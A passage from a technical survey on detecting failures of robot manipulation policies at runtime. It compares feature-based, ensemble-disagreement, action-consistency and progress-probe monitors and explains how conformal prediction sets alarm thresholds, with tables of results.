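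But many unusual frames were harmless, such as those with loose screws on the workbench or a person walking past in the background. When Rolland and colleagues counted alarms on harmless changes as mistakes, the share of soldering frames that FIDeL correctly left unflagged fell by 23 percentage points. They then added a vision-language model that compares the current image with the expert's and judges whether the difference threatens the task. With this filter, FIDeL flagged 85.8% of the failure frames and left 74.8% of the others unflagged. The filter dismissed a few real failures and takes a lot of computation.

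The score from a detector that reads the policy's own features is also an imperfect measure of how much a change harms performance. Keller and colleagues found that changes that were easier to detect generally did more harm, with a rank correlation between 0.75 and 0.79. But mild image noise raised the wrist-camera score without lowering success. Some changes that the decoder head detected almost perfectly lowered success by less than 20 points, while others led to complete failure. Certain changes to the scene lowered success by about 40 points, although the head detected them only moderately well.

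On real robots, this can make an alarm useless. When Xu and colleagues set their thresholds on familiar conditions and then tested with the crumpled or green towel, most scores produced more false alarms, and some flagged nearly every successful rollout. They suggest that some of these successes may have deserved an alarm because the robot's movements were slow or jerky. Even so, a robot that stops whenever the towel is green isn't practical for folding green towels.

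### Learning from labeled successes and failures

A monitor can learn to separate harmless changes from harmful ones if it has examples of both. *SAFE* takes features from a VLA's final layer and trains a small network to turn them into a risk score. Each training rollout needs only one label, success or failure. In plots of π0-FAST's features, failures from different tasks fell in the same region, which suggests a detector might also work on tasks outside its training set.

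In one simulated rollout of such a task, OpenVLA missed its grasp but went on to the placing motion, and the detector raised an alarm. The policy's token probabilities can stay high after such a mistake.

The table gives each method's AUROC for detecting failures on tasks the detectors were not trained on. All the methods had access to labeled failures. The researchers adapted the distance scores so that risk rises when the features are far from those of successes and close to those of failures.

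| Method | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Random network distillation | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| logpZO | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Nearest neighbors (cosine) | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| SAFE, simple network | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
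| SAFE, recurrent network | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The SAFE detectors' scores fell less when the task changed. On tasks used for training, the simple network averaged 0.81 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.80, so nearly all of the gap between them appeared on new tasks. But plain distances did as well as SAFE or better for π0-FAST and π0 on LIBERO-10. SAFE's largest gain came on SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, which had only one held-out task for each of two robots.

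The policies had already been trained on the held-out LIBERO tasks, so a test on a real Franka arm came closer to showing how detectors handle unfamiliar tasks. In that test, π0-FAST attempted 13 tasks without additional training for them. With three tasks held out, a SAFE detector again ranked failures best, and a nearest-neighbor distance came second. The AUROC in these tests uses the highest score in the whole rollout, so it doesn't show how early a warning would come.

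Godwin scored rollouts partway through instead. CalVLA, which retrains the policy's token confidence, had an AUROC about 0.10 higher than the linear readout of OpenVLA's features, but the 95% interval (−0.01 to 0.20) includes zero. The readout is safer to add because it doesn't alter the policy's actions. Godwin trained and tested both methods on the same ten tasks, changing only the starting positions, so the results don't show whether either would work on new tasks.

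*VLAConf* uses failures more sparingly. It first trains a familiarity score on successful demonstrations alone. Every recorded moment gets a random list of +1s and −1s as its target, and a network learns to predict the list from the VLA's features. If $n$ moments look the same to the network, its best prediction is the average of their lists, and random signs tend to cancel. For a list of $d$ entries, the expected size of the prediction $v$ is

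$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|v\|^2}{d}\right]=\frac{1}{n}$$

A pattern that occurred once scores 1, and one that occurred 100 times scores about 0.01. Labeled successes and failures are used only to fit the two parameters of a curve that converts this score into a probability of success.

On three standard LIBERO suites, VLAConf detected π0.5's failures with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.73 for a linear classifier trained directly on labeled outcomes. Much of this advantage seems to come from using the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suspicious afterward. Without the step number, VLAConf's Brier score was 0.088, only slightly better than the 0.094 from always forecasting the average success rate. Adding the step number lowered it to 0.067, though part of that improvement may come from slow rollouts tending to fail.

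The real-robot results are less encouraging. Over 151 rollouts, VLAConf's Brier scores were 0.05 for putting a cup on a table, 0.15 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.27 for folding a towel. Always forecasting each task's own success rate would have given 0.04, 0.15 and 0.25. VLAConf was therefore no more accurate than forecasts that can't distinguish one rollout from another, although those forecasts use success rates known only after the rollouts.

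### What failure data costs

Training a detector on failures means letting the robot fail. For its real-robot test, *SAFE* collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, 780 rollouts in all. Godwin notes that physical failures can damage hardware or create hazards, and suggests using recordings of supervised attempts, or simulated failures checked against real observations. Labeling whole rollouts takes less work than labeling each step, but it also marks the correct early actions of a failed attempt as signs of failure.

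Failures take longer to collect when the policy is better. In *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026), a simulated π0 policy failed in only 16 of 452 training rollouts under familiar conditions. Even a large collection may leave out the failures that matter most, because previously recorded failures may not cover those that occur under new conditions (*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, 2026).

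In SAFECAST, Rajaprakash and colleagues try to close this gap by adding distracting objects, altering the scene or rewording the instruction, then running the policy again and labeling the outcome. They use the new rollouts to train a SAFE-style detector and set its threshold, then test it on stronger changes, including new objects and tasks. The table compares F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. Each score is an average over nine threshold settings.

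| Policy and setting | SAFE | SAFECAST | Always predict failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four settings, but on the real arm with π0, both scored below a monitor that always predicts failure. F1 gives constant alarms a high score when failures are common, and the detectors' scores are averaged over thresholds, including some poor ones. Still, the result shows that a detector may add little under a large change. The result also required 148 labeled real rollouts for each policy.

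Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a detector on simulated rollouts and set its threshold on real ones. It did better than a detector that used only the smaller real dataset. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses unfamiliarity as an input to a failure predictor. It estimates what kind of change the robot faces from the first image and the instruction, then combines this estimate with features and actions from the rollout. Both methods need labeled outcomes, and Rajaprakash and colleagues warn that their detector may become less reliable when the robot meets a kind of change that was not in its training rollouts.

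## Detecting doubt from disagreement among actions

A monitor that compares inputs with the demonstrations may raise an alarm at a green towel even if the robot folds it well. Other monitors compare the policy's actions with one another. If several versions of a policy, or several samples from one policy, give similar movements for the green towel, the new color has probably made little difference. How strongly agreement supports this conclusion depends on whether the actions came from different versions or from a single policy.

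### What one policy's samples can't separate

Samples from a single diffusion or flow policy differ only because their starting noise differs. The network's weights stay the same, so the spread of the samples doesn't measure how differently other networks that fit the same demonstrations would act. A wide spread can mean that several actions are reasonable in that situation (aleatoric uncertainty) or that the policy has too little data about it (epistemic uncertainty), and a narrow spread doesn't rule out missing data.

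An ensemble of separately trained networks provides several actions to compare for the same input. The networks start from different random weights or see the demonstrations in a different order. The training loss pushes them toward the same output where demonstrations are plentiful, but not where there are none, so their outputs there depend on these differences in training and tend to disagree. Keller and colleagues therefore describe disagreement as an indirect sign of how well the demonstrations cover a situation.

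Entropy puts this into numbers. The entropy of a distribution $p$ is $H(p)=-\sum p\log_2 p$, which is 0 bits when one action is certain and 1 bit for an even choice between two. For $M$ networks with outputs $p_i$ and average output $\bar p$,

$$\text{epistemic uncertainty} = H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}H(p_i)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the average uncertainty within each network, which counts as aleatoric. The table shows this calculation for two networks that choose between left and right.

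| Situation | Network A, left | Network B, left | Total entropy | Average entropy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fork | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Gravel bend, networks differ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Gravel bend, networks agree | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average output is the same at the fork and at the first gravel bend, so distinguishing them requires comparing the two networks' outputs. If the second gravel bend goes right, both networks are wrong, but their disagreement score is as low as at the familiar fork.

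Networks can agree like this even where they have no data, if they extrapolate in the same way. In the earlier cup example, one network learned a logit of $2x$. Suppose another learns $1.8x$. At $x=5$, far beyond the demonstrations, they assign probabilities of 0.99995 and 0.9999 to reaching right. Networks can also agree because they learned the same shortcut. If the layout of the scene predicts the correct movement in every demonstration, both networks may learn to follow the layout. Keller and colleagues cite evidence that ensemble members often converge to similar functions, and that their disagreement can reflect noise in the data more closely than gaps in the data.

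### Velocity-field disagreement

Flow policies produce samples without probabilities, so the entropy formula doesn't apply to them directly. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) derive a substitute called velocity-field disagreement (VFD).

They start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D(p\,\|\,q)$, the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from $p$, which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The epistemic uncertainty above equals the average divergence of each network from $\bar p$. Since $\bar p$ is hard to handle for flow models, they compare the networks in pairs, which gives an upper bound:

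$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_i D(p_i\,\|\,\bar p)\;\le\;\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}D(p_i\,\|\,p_j)$$

The bound can be loose. For the gravel bend where the networks differ, it gives 3.2 bits of epistemic uncertainty, while the exact formula gives 0.92 and can never give more than 1 bit for two networks. The bound may still rank situations in a useful order, which is enough for an alarm threshold.

The next step expresses each divergence through velocities. A flow policy moves a noisy action $x_s$ from pure noise at $s=0$ to a finished action at $s=1$, following a velocity field $u_s$. For the usual kind of flow, Römer and colleagues prove that

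$$D(p^1\,\|\,p^2)=\int_0^1\frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|u^1_s(x_s)-u^2_s(x_s)\big\|^2\,ds$$

where the average is over noisy actions from the first policy. The weight $s/(1-s)$ is 0.11 at $s=0.1$ and 9 at $s=0.9$. A difference in velocity counts for more near the end, when little noise remains to blur it.

If two policies have Gaussian action distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $\Delta$ apart, the integral equals $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$, so it measures the gap between the means relative to the spread of each policy's actions. When the means are 2 centimeters apart, the divergence is 2 if $\sigma$ is 1 centimeter, but only 0.125 if $\sigma$ is 4 centimeters.

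To compute the score, the first network generates an action in its usual ten steps. At each step, the second network also calculates a velocity for the same partly finished action. The networks then swap roles. With $N$ steps, the score is

$$\text{VFD}=\frac{1}{M(M-1)N}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{i\neq j}\sum_{\ell}\frac{s_\ell}{1-s_\ell}\,\big\|v^i(x^i_\ell)-v^j(x^i_\ell)\big\|^2$$

where $v^i$ is the velocity from network $i$, $x^i_\ell$ is that network's partly finished action at step $\ell$, and the average is over starting noise. A random choice of route doesn't count as disagreement here. If both networks have learned to push a block from either side, their velocities match along both routes, even though two independently sampled actions might go opposite ways.

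Pretraining several large policies would take too much compute, so Römer and colleagues build an ensemble by fine-tuning one pretrained policy twice on the same data in different orders. However, the two copies may share mistakes from pretraining.

### Fewer false alarms, at a price

Römer and colleagues first checked whether VFD was higher at the start of tasks on which a policy did badly. They tested SmolVLA, X-VLA and FastWAM, a world action model, on the ten tasks of LIBERO-10. The table gives rank correlations with the sign reversed, so 1 would mean success always fell as uncertainty rose.

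| Score | SmolVLA | X-VLA | FastWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VFD | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Distance between the two networks' actions | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.12 |
| Entropy of sampled actions | 0.31 | 0.14 | −0.29 |

VFD also did better than four other scores. The closest was GU, which fits a single bell curve to the actions of all the networks and measures the curve's entropy. Its correlation was 0.05 to 0.17 lower than VFD's. DECU, which compares the networks at one step of generation, did worse. Two scores based on language-token probabilities, which only SmolVLA provides, had correlations of 0.10 and −0.04.

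The correlation may show mainly that the score distinguishes tasks a policy has practiced from tasks it hasn't. The same may be true of Keller and colleagues' tests, which used the same setup.

Römer and colleagues obtained better evidence by monitoring rollouts on Push-T (the task with the T-shaped block), LIBERO-Plus, and a real arm with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. VFD averaged 72% balanced accuracy, 8 points above the next-best method, the density score logpZO. It left 81% of successful rollouts unflagged, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for random network distillation, the other novelty detector.

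These figures imply that VFD caught about 63% of failures and logpZO about 70%, if the averages cover the same tests. VFD raises fewer false alarms when a policy copes with something new, but it seems to miss slightly more failures.

The extra computation is noticeable on a real robot. In the table, a "noise level" is a value of $s$ at which the networks' velocities are compared.

| Version of VFD | Balanced accuracy | Added time per prediction |
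|---|---|---|
| Four networks | 0.78 | 251 ms |
| Two networks | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two networks, one noise level | 0.72 | 49 ms |
| Two networks, one noise level, one sample | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| One network and a perturbed copy | 0.68 | 29 ms |

Römer and colleagues also used VFD to choose which demonstrations to collect. This tests whether the score reflects missing knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), because new data should help most where that uncertainty is high. After 150 new demonstrations of three real tasks, average success was 47%, which was 8 to 25 percentage points higher than with the other selection methods.

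### Perturbing one network instead of training two

The perturbed copy in the last row of the table is the original network with small random changes to its weights. These changes should have little effect on the action where the demonstrations firmly determine it, but may change it a lot elsewhere.

*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* applies this idea to π0.5. It makes four altered copies of the policy by changing selected weight matrices $W$:

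$$W^{(k)}=W+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\,A^{(k)}B^{(k)\top}$$

Here $A^{(k)}$ and $B^{(k)}$ are narrow matrices of random numbers, $d$ is the number of inputs to the layer, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the change. The original and the copies use the same starting noise, so any variance among their actions comes from the weights. The robot executes the original's action.

Over 6,000 LIBERO-PRO rollouts, the variance with perturbed weights had an average AUROC of 0.866 and a balanced accuracy of 0.760. Applying the same variance formula to ordinary samples from the unaltered policy gave 0.814 and 0.712, and the entropy of those samples gave 0.843 and 0.706. Perturbing the weights helped, but the ordinary samples already contained much of the useful information.

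The method sometimes catches a mistake that the policy carries out smoothly. In one rollout, π0.5 grasped a bowl correctly but carried it to the plate's old position, and the score crossed the alarm threshold before the failure. The method was much weaker when objects in the Object suite had moved, with an AUROC of 0.640. Ordinary sampling scored 0.484, no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 usually goes to an object's old place after such a move, and if the altered copies go there too, their actions will agree.

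The perturbation strength $\sigma$ also needs tuning. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on a real arm, where 0.3 gave an AUROC of only 0.40. The researchers chose the value for the real arm using 20 successful and 10 failed rollouts, so the method requires some failures, though no extra training. When they replaced the green cup from the demonstrations with a black one, the method's AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.948 for random network distillation.

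### Better measures for a single policy

Variance is a poor measure of doubt when a task has several good solutions. Suppose half of a policy's sampled actions reach for the left side of a box and half for the right, in two tight clusters 20 centimeters apart. Their standard deviation is 10 centimeters. A second policy's samples spread evenly over 16 centimeters, with a standard deviation of 4.6. Judged by variance, the first policy is less certain, even though its samples settle on two clear options while the second policy's samples favor no option. If a monitor sorts the samples into 1-centimeter bins, the entropy is 1 bit for the first policy and 4 bits for the second.

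FIPER, the monitor in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, measures entropy this way at each future step of an action chunk and adds up the results. Successful rollouts can also have high entropy, for instance because the demonstrators were inconsistent, so FIPER also uses random network distillation to check for unfamiliar observations.

On three simulated and two real tasks, combining entropy and novelty gave an average balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for entropy alone and 0.67 for novelty alone. When either signal was enough to raise an alarm, the best version reached only 0.68 and flagged 57% of successful rollouts. At one setting, FIPER caught 91% of failures but also flagged 35% of successes. A stricter threshold caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successes, which gave the same balanced accuracy.

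Diffusion policies offer another signal, the loss that they were trained to minimize. Lee, Kang and Kuo (2024), in *Diff-DAgger*, use it to decide when a robot should ask an expert to take over:

1. The policy generates an action for the present observation.
2. The monitor adds fresh noise to that action, and the network tries to remove it.
3. The monitor compares the network's error with its errors on the training data.
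4. If the error stays unusually high for several steps in a row, the robot asks for help.

They illustrate the advantage with a robot that can go around a circle in either direction. Where the paths divide, separately trained policies produce widely varying actions because some go one way and some the other. The denoising error stays low there because both directions are familiar. This example shows a problem with measuring the variance of an ensemble's actions, but not with VFD, which compares velocities for the same partly finished action.

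In simulated tasks with camera images, the denoising error predicted failure with an F1 score 42.7% higher than that of an ensemble of five policies, and 22.6% higher than that of ThriftyDAgger, which adds an estimate of risk. It was also 7.8 times faster, including training. A possible weakness is that the network checks its own output. If it responds to an unfamiliar image with a motion copied from training, as the cup-grasping policy did, it might also denoise that motion with little error.

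### Comparing successive plans

A policy that predicts action chunks usually makes more than one prediction for the same moment. If it predicts 16 actions and the robot executes the first 8, the other 8 cover the same moments as the first half of the next chunk. A large change between the two predictions may mean that the policy is switching between plans.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, turned this into a monitor called STAC. Comparing one sampled chunk with the next could be misleading, because a policy may simply sample a left-hand route first and a right-hand route afterward. STAC therefore draws many chunks each time and compares the two distributions. If the robot executes $k$ actions between predictions, the score after $j$ comparisons is

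$$\eta=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\,\tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big)$$

where $\bar\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the old and new distributions for the overlapping moments and $\hat D$ is a statistical distance between them. Adding up the distances lets STAC detect slight but persistent jitter as well as sudden changes.

In a simulated task, two mobile robots had to close a box. Their policy succeeded in 91% of familiar trials but only 41% of trials with unfamiliar box sizes. Across both kinds of trial, STAC caught 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 6% of successes. Monitors that measured how similar observations were to familiar ones flagged every success with an unfamiliar box. A denoising-loss score similar to Diff-DAgger's did nearly as well as STAC on this task but worse on Push-T, which can be done in more ways.

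STAC did less well in later comparisons, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.68 in the FIPER study. The researchers point out that a policy's action distribution also changes when it settles on one of several good routes, which isn't a sign of trouble. They also found that adding up scores over the whole rollout detects failures largely because failed rollouts last longer. The total grows with time even if nothing unusual happens, so it may cross the threshold too late to prevent the failure.

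*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated sampling by monitoring only the action chunks that the policy has already produced. The monitor calculates the mean squared difference between two successive chunks where they overlap. It also measures the overall magnitude of the newest chunk, since oversized corrections often come before a failure. A small recurrent network estimates the probability of failure from the history of these two numbers, along with the elapsed time and the instruction. The monitor adds about 3 milliseconds per prediction, but it needs labeled successes and failures for training.

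Huang and colleagues measured how well monitors ranked failures using only the first quarter of each rollout. ActProbe's AUROC averaged 0.76 over nine combinations of policy and tasks, 0.05 higher than that of a SAFE detector, which reads the policy's internal features. On tasks the monitors had not been trained on, the gap was 0.09. They then used ActProbe, without retraining it, on a humanoid robot for two new tasks. It classified 6 of 12 rollouts correctly in one task and 5 of 12 in the other. The SAFE detector classified 2 and 3 correctly, but random guessing would have averaged 6 correct in each task.

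### Steady movement toward the wrong goal

If a plate has moved, a policy may still carry a bowl smoothly to the plate's old position. Each new chunk of actions is consistent with the last, so STAC detects no failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) also describes robots that stall or drift away because their policies keep producing nearly the same output. In tests made up mainly of such steady failures, STAC detected only 44% of failures.

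Agia and colleagues therefore combined STAC with a second monitor in a system called Sentinel. The second monitor is a general-purpose vision-language model that assesses whether the robot is still making progress, given a description of the task, a video of the rollout so far, the time elapsed and the time limit. Together the two monitors caught 93% of failures in the same tests, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. On a real robot pushing a chair, STAC caught 8 of 10 failures, the vision-language model caught 9, and together they caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs.

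GPT-4o needed video, because it judged every box-closing rollout a failure when given only a single image. It also took 14 seconds on average to respond. Agia and colleagues consider this delay acceptable because steady failures develop slowly and rarely need urgent action. Waiting is reasonable for a stalled arm, but less so for one steadily carrying a full cup toward the edge of a table.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, look for signs of progress inside the policy itself. They label each moment $t$ of a successful demonstration of length $T$ with the fraction of time remaining, $1-t/T$, and fit a linear function that predicts this fraction from π0.5's internal features. During a rollout, the monitor compares the prediction $\hat\zeta$ with the fraction expected from the average length $\mu$ of a successful demonstration:

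$$\text{score}=\hat\zeta-\left(1-\frac{t}{\mu}\right)$$

If successful demonstrations take 200 steps on average, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. If the features indicate that 60% remains, the score is 0.35 and the robot is well behind. This method could detect a robot that moves steadily but never picks up the bowl, and it needs no examples of failure for training. The calculation takes about 0.03 milliseconds because the policy has already computed the features.

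In six simulated tasks, the probe separated failed rollouts from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.793 for FIPER's entropy score and 0.477 for STAC. On tasks left out of its training, the probe scored 0.900, while logpZO fell from 0.904 to 0.634. With a threshold that flagged 5% of successes, the probe detected 19% of failures by halfway through the rollout and 64% by the end. Some of this performance may come from elapsed time alone. When a rollout reaches twice the usual length, the expected fraction remaining is −1, so the score is at least 1 even if the features indicate that the task is finished.

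On a real arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested whether the monitors could distinguish moments after a failure from normal ones. The overall AUROC was 0.78 for the probe and 0.45 for STAC. The probe scored 0.87 on stacking blocks but only 0.26 on pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling any. Beans can spill even when the arm moves normally, and they take up very little of the image. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest the policy's features may hardly change during a spill.

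## Setting an alarm threshold and counting false alarms

Each of these monitors produces a score, and its designer has to decide how high the score may go before the robot stops. Many designers use conformal prediction, which sets the threshold from successful rollouts alone and limits how often a successful rollout triggers a false alarm.

### The ranking rule

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the policy until it has succeeded $n$ times, recording the monitor's score throughout.
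2. For each of these calibration rollouts, keep only the highest score.
3. Sort the $n$ highest scores from lowest to highest.
4. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, use the score at rank $k$ as the threshold, where $\lceil\,\rceil$ means rounding up:

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the reasoning. If a new successful rollout comes from the same source as the other $n$, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. Of those places, $n+1-k$ lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is $(n+1-k)/(n+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$. The argument works for any score, good or bad.

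With 20 rollouts and a 5% false-alarm target, $21 \times 0.95 = 19.95$, which rounds up to 20, so the threshold is the highest of the 20 scores. The chance of a false alarm is 1 in 21, or 4.8%. With 10 rollouts, $11 \times 0.95 = 10.45$, which rounds up to 11. There is no eleventh score, so the rule sets the threshold at infinity and the monitor never raises an alarm. The lowest target that 10 rollouts can support is 1 in 11, or 9.1%, and a 1% target requires at least 99 rollouts.

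Robot studies often work close to this limit. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used 19 successful rollouts per task, the fewest that allow a 5% target. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (FIPER) used only 10 for each of its two real tasks. It reports averages over ten targets from 1% to 10%, but 10 rollouts are enough only for the 10% target.

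### One score per rollout

Step 2 matters because a monitor checks its score many times per rollout. Suppose it checks 100 times, and the designer sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of all individual scores. Successful rollouts will then exceed the threshold five times on average. If the checks were independent, 99.4% of successful rollouts would contain at least one false alarm. Neighboring scores are usually similar, so the real figure would be lower, but it isn't guaranteed to be near 5%. Ranking rollouts by their highest scores avoids this problem.

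A single constant threshold has a weakness of its own. If scores normally rise during a grasp, the grasp determines the threshold, and the monitor may miss something odd while the arm is moving freely. FAIL-Detect and FIPER can therefore use a threshold that varies over time. The designer splits the successful rollouts into two groups. The first group gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each moment and a scale $s_t$ for how much scores normally vary. For each rollout $j$ in the second group, the designer finds the largest deviation from that average:

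$$R_j=\max_t \frac{|\text{score}_j(t)-\mu_t|}{s_t}, \qquad \text{threshold}(t)=\mu_t+h\,s_t$$

Ranking the values of $R_j$ as before gives $h$. Each rollout still contributes one number, so the bound covers the whole rollout. Suppose the average score is 2 with a scale of 1 in free movement, and 10 with a scale of 4 during the grasp. If $h$ is 2.5, the thresholds are 4.5 and 20. A score of 8 in free movement then raises an alarm, which it would not do under a constant threshold of 20.

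The split leaves fewer rollouts for the ranking. For their towel-folding robot, Xu and colleagues used 7 successes for the average and 23 for the ranking, so the lowest false-alarm rate they could target was 1 in 24. The method also assumes that events happen at about the same time in every success. A robot that grasps an object on its second try is behind schedule and may set off an alarm even though it is doing fine.

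The table compares three thresholds for FIPER. The first treats each moment separately and so has no bound for the whole rollout.

| Threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average time of alarm, as a share of the maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each moment | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Constant, whole rollouts | 59% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Time-varying, whole rollouts | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |

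Neither bounded threshold is better in every setting. When Xu and colleagues replaced STAC's constant threshold with a time-varying one, its average alarm in the nut-fitting task came at step 119 instead of step 352. Successful rollouts took about 151 steps, so the constant threshold's average alarm came too late to be useful for stopping the robot. But across eight settings, the time-varying threshold raised STAC's weighted accuracy in five and lowered it in three.

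### What the bound covers

Under this bound, a new successful rollout has probability at most $\alpha$ of ever triggering an alarm, provided that it comes from the same conditions as the calibration rollouts. Formally, the new rollout and the calibration rollouts must be exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution doesn't depend on their order.

This probability is also an average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have collected, so the false-alarm rate for any one set can be higher. With 20 rollouts and the highest score as the threshold, the true rate exceeds 10% if none of the 20 came from the highest-scoring tenth of all successful rollouts, which has a $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, chance of happening. The chance that the true rate exceeds 5% is 36%.

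The true false-alarm rate varies less when the threshold is set from more rollouts, typically by about 5 percentage points with 20 rollouts and 0.7 with 1,000, according to a formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024). A designer who uses the highest score as the threshold needs 45 rollouts to be 90% sure that the true rate is below 5%. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) reports that conformal failure predictors met their target on average, but many individual predictors missed it. It recommends a PAC-Bayes guarantee instead, which lets the designer choose how small the chance of getting a bad predictor should be.

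The bound holds regardless of how many failures the monitor catches. A monitor that assigned each rollout a random number would satisfy it and catch about 5% of failures. Huang and Cai compared several scores, including one from their own monitor, FoMo-FD, which learns how the camera view normally changes over a short window given the robot's commands and measures how unusual the actual change was. They calibrated all the scores in the same way, with a 5% target, and tested them on 320 failures and 80 successes. False-alarm rates ranged from 0% to 7.5%, but the share of failures caught ranged from 1.6% to 95.6%. FoMo-FD with the wrist camera caught the most failures and raised false alarms in 2 of the 80 successes. It caught 98.7% of the failures that the researchers had induced and 87.8% of those that occurred naturally.

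The bound also stops holding when conditions change, which is when a monitor matters most. FIPER's tests included altered objects and starting positions. The target false-alarm rates averaged 5.5%, but the two thresholds with the bound flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs, and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* attributes the excess to the altered scenes. On the real towel tasks, where thresholds set under familiar conditions produced many false alarms, Xu and colleagues could reduce them by recalibrating, but only with successful runs from the new condition. The changes can also be gradual. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave as reasons why the bound doesn't strictly hold in deployment.

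A threshold can still work after conditions change. In simulation, Xu and colleagues found that thresholds set on familiar rollouts worked after they raised the camera. But this is an experimental result about one change, and the theorem didn't guarantee it.

### Bounds on other quantities

A designer who has examples of errors can bound missed warnings instead. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) calibrates on $N$ states in which a person judged that the robot was in trouble. The system measures the distance from each of these states to its nearest neighbor among the others, and ranks the distances to choose a radius $r$. It then warns whenever the robot's state comes within $r$ of any of the $N$ states.

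The method misses an error state with probability at most a chosen $\epsilon$. If 20% of rollouts fail and at most 2% of all rollouts may fail without a warning, $\epsilon$ must be 10% or less. A smaller $\epsilon$ means a larger radius and usually more false alarms. The method assumes that future errors resemble past ones, so it can still miss a new kind of failure.

Online methods drop the assumption that conditions stay the same, but they need feedback during use. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, put an interval around the robot's predicted action and adjust its width $q$ whenever an expert shows the right action:

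$$q_{t+1}=q_t+\frac{\gamma}{p_t}\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the expert's action fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $p_t$ is the probability of receiving feedback at time $t$. With constant feedback, $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size of 1 millimeter, the interval widens by 0.9 millimeters after a miss and narrows by 0.1 millimeters after a hit. Its width therefore settles where about one in ten of the expert's actions falls outside. If feedback comes only a fifth of the time, each adjustment is five times larger. When the interval gets too wide, the robot asks for help.

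The long-run share of misses approaches $\alpha$ however the data change, as long as feedback keeps arriving with a known probability. Long stretches of misses can still occur, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite. The bound concerns agreement with the expert's actions, not task failures or false alarms.

In a simulated test, an expert changed the place where a cup should go. With this approach, expert interventions rose from about 20% of the time to 60%, compared with about 30% for a method that relied on disagreement within an ensemble. When the robot's starting position changed instead, the two methods performed similarly. The evidence for this approach is therefore stronger when the expert's behavior changes than when the scene is unfamiliar.

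### How many alarms are real

Even a monitor that meets its target can produce mostly false alarms, because failures may be rare. Take 1,000 rollouts of a policy that fails 2% of the time, and a monitor that catches 80% of failures and flags 5% of successes. It catches 16 of the 20 failures and flags 49 of the 980 successes. Of its 65 alarms, 16 are real, or about one in four. In general, if a share $\pi$ of rollouts fail, and the monitor catches a share $d$ of failures and flags a share $f$ of successes, then

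$$\text{share of alarms that are real}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

The table applies this formula to the measured rates for FoMo-FD and FIPER, assuming that the same rates hold in use.

| Monitor | Caught | Flagged | Real alarms if 2% fail | Real alarms if 20% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| FoMo-FD, wrist camera | 95.6% | 2.5% | 44% | 91% |
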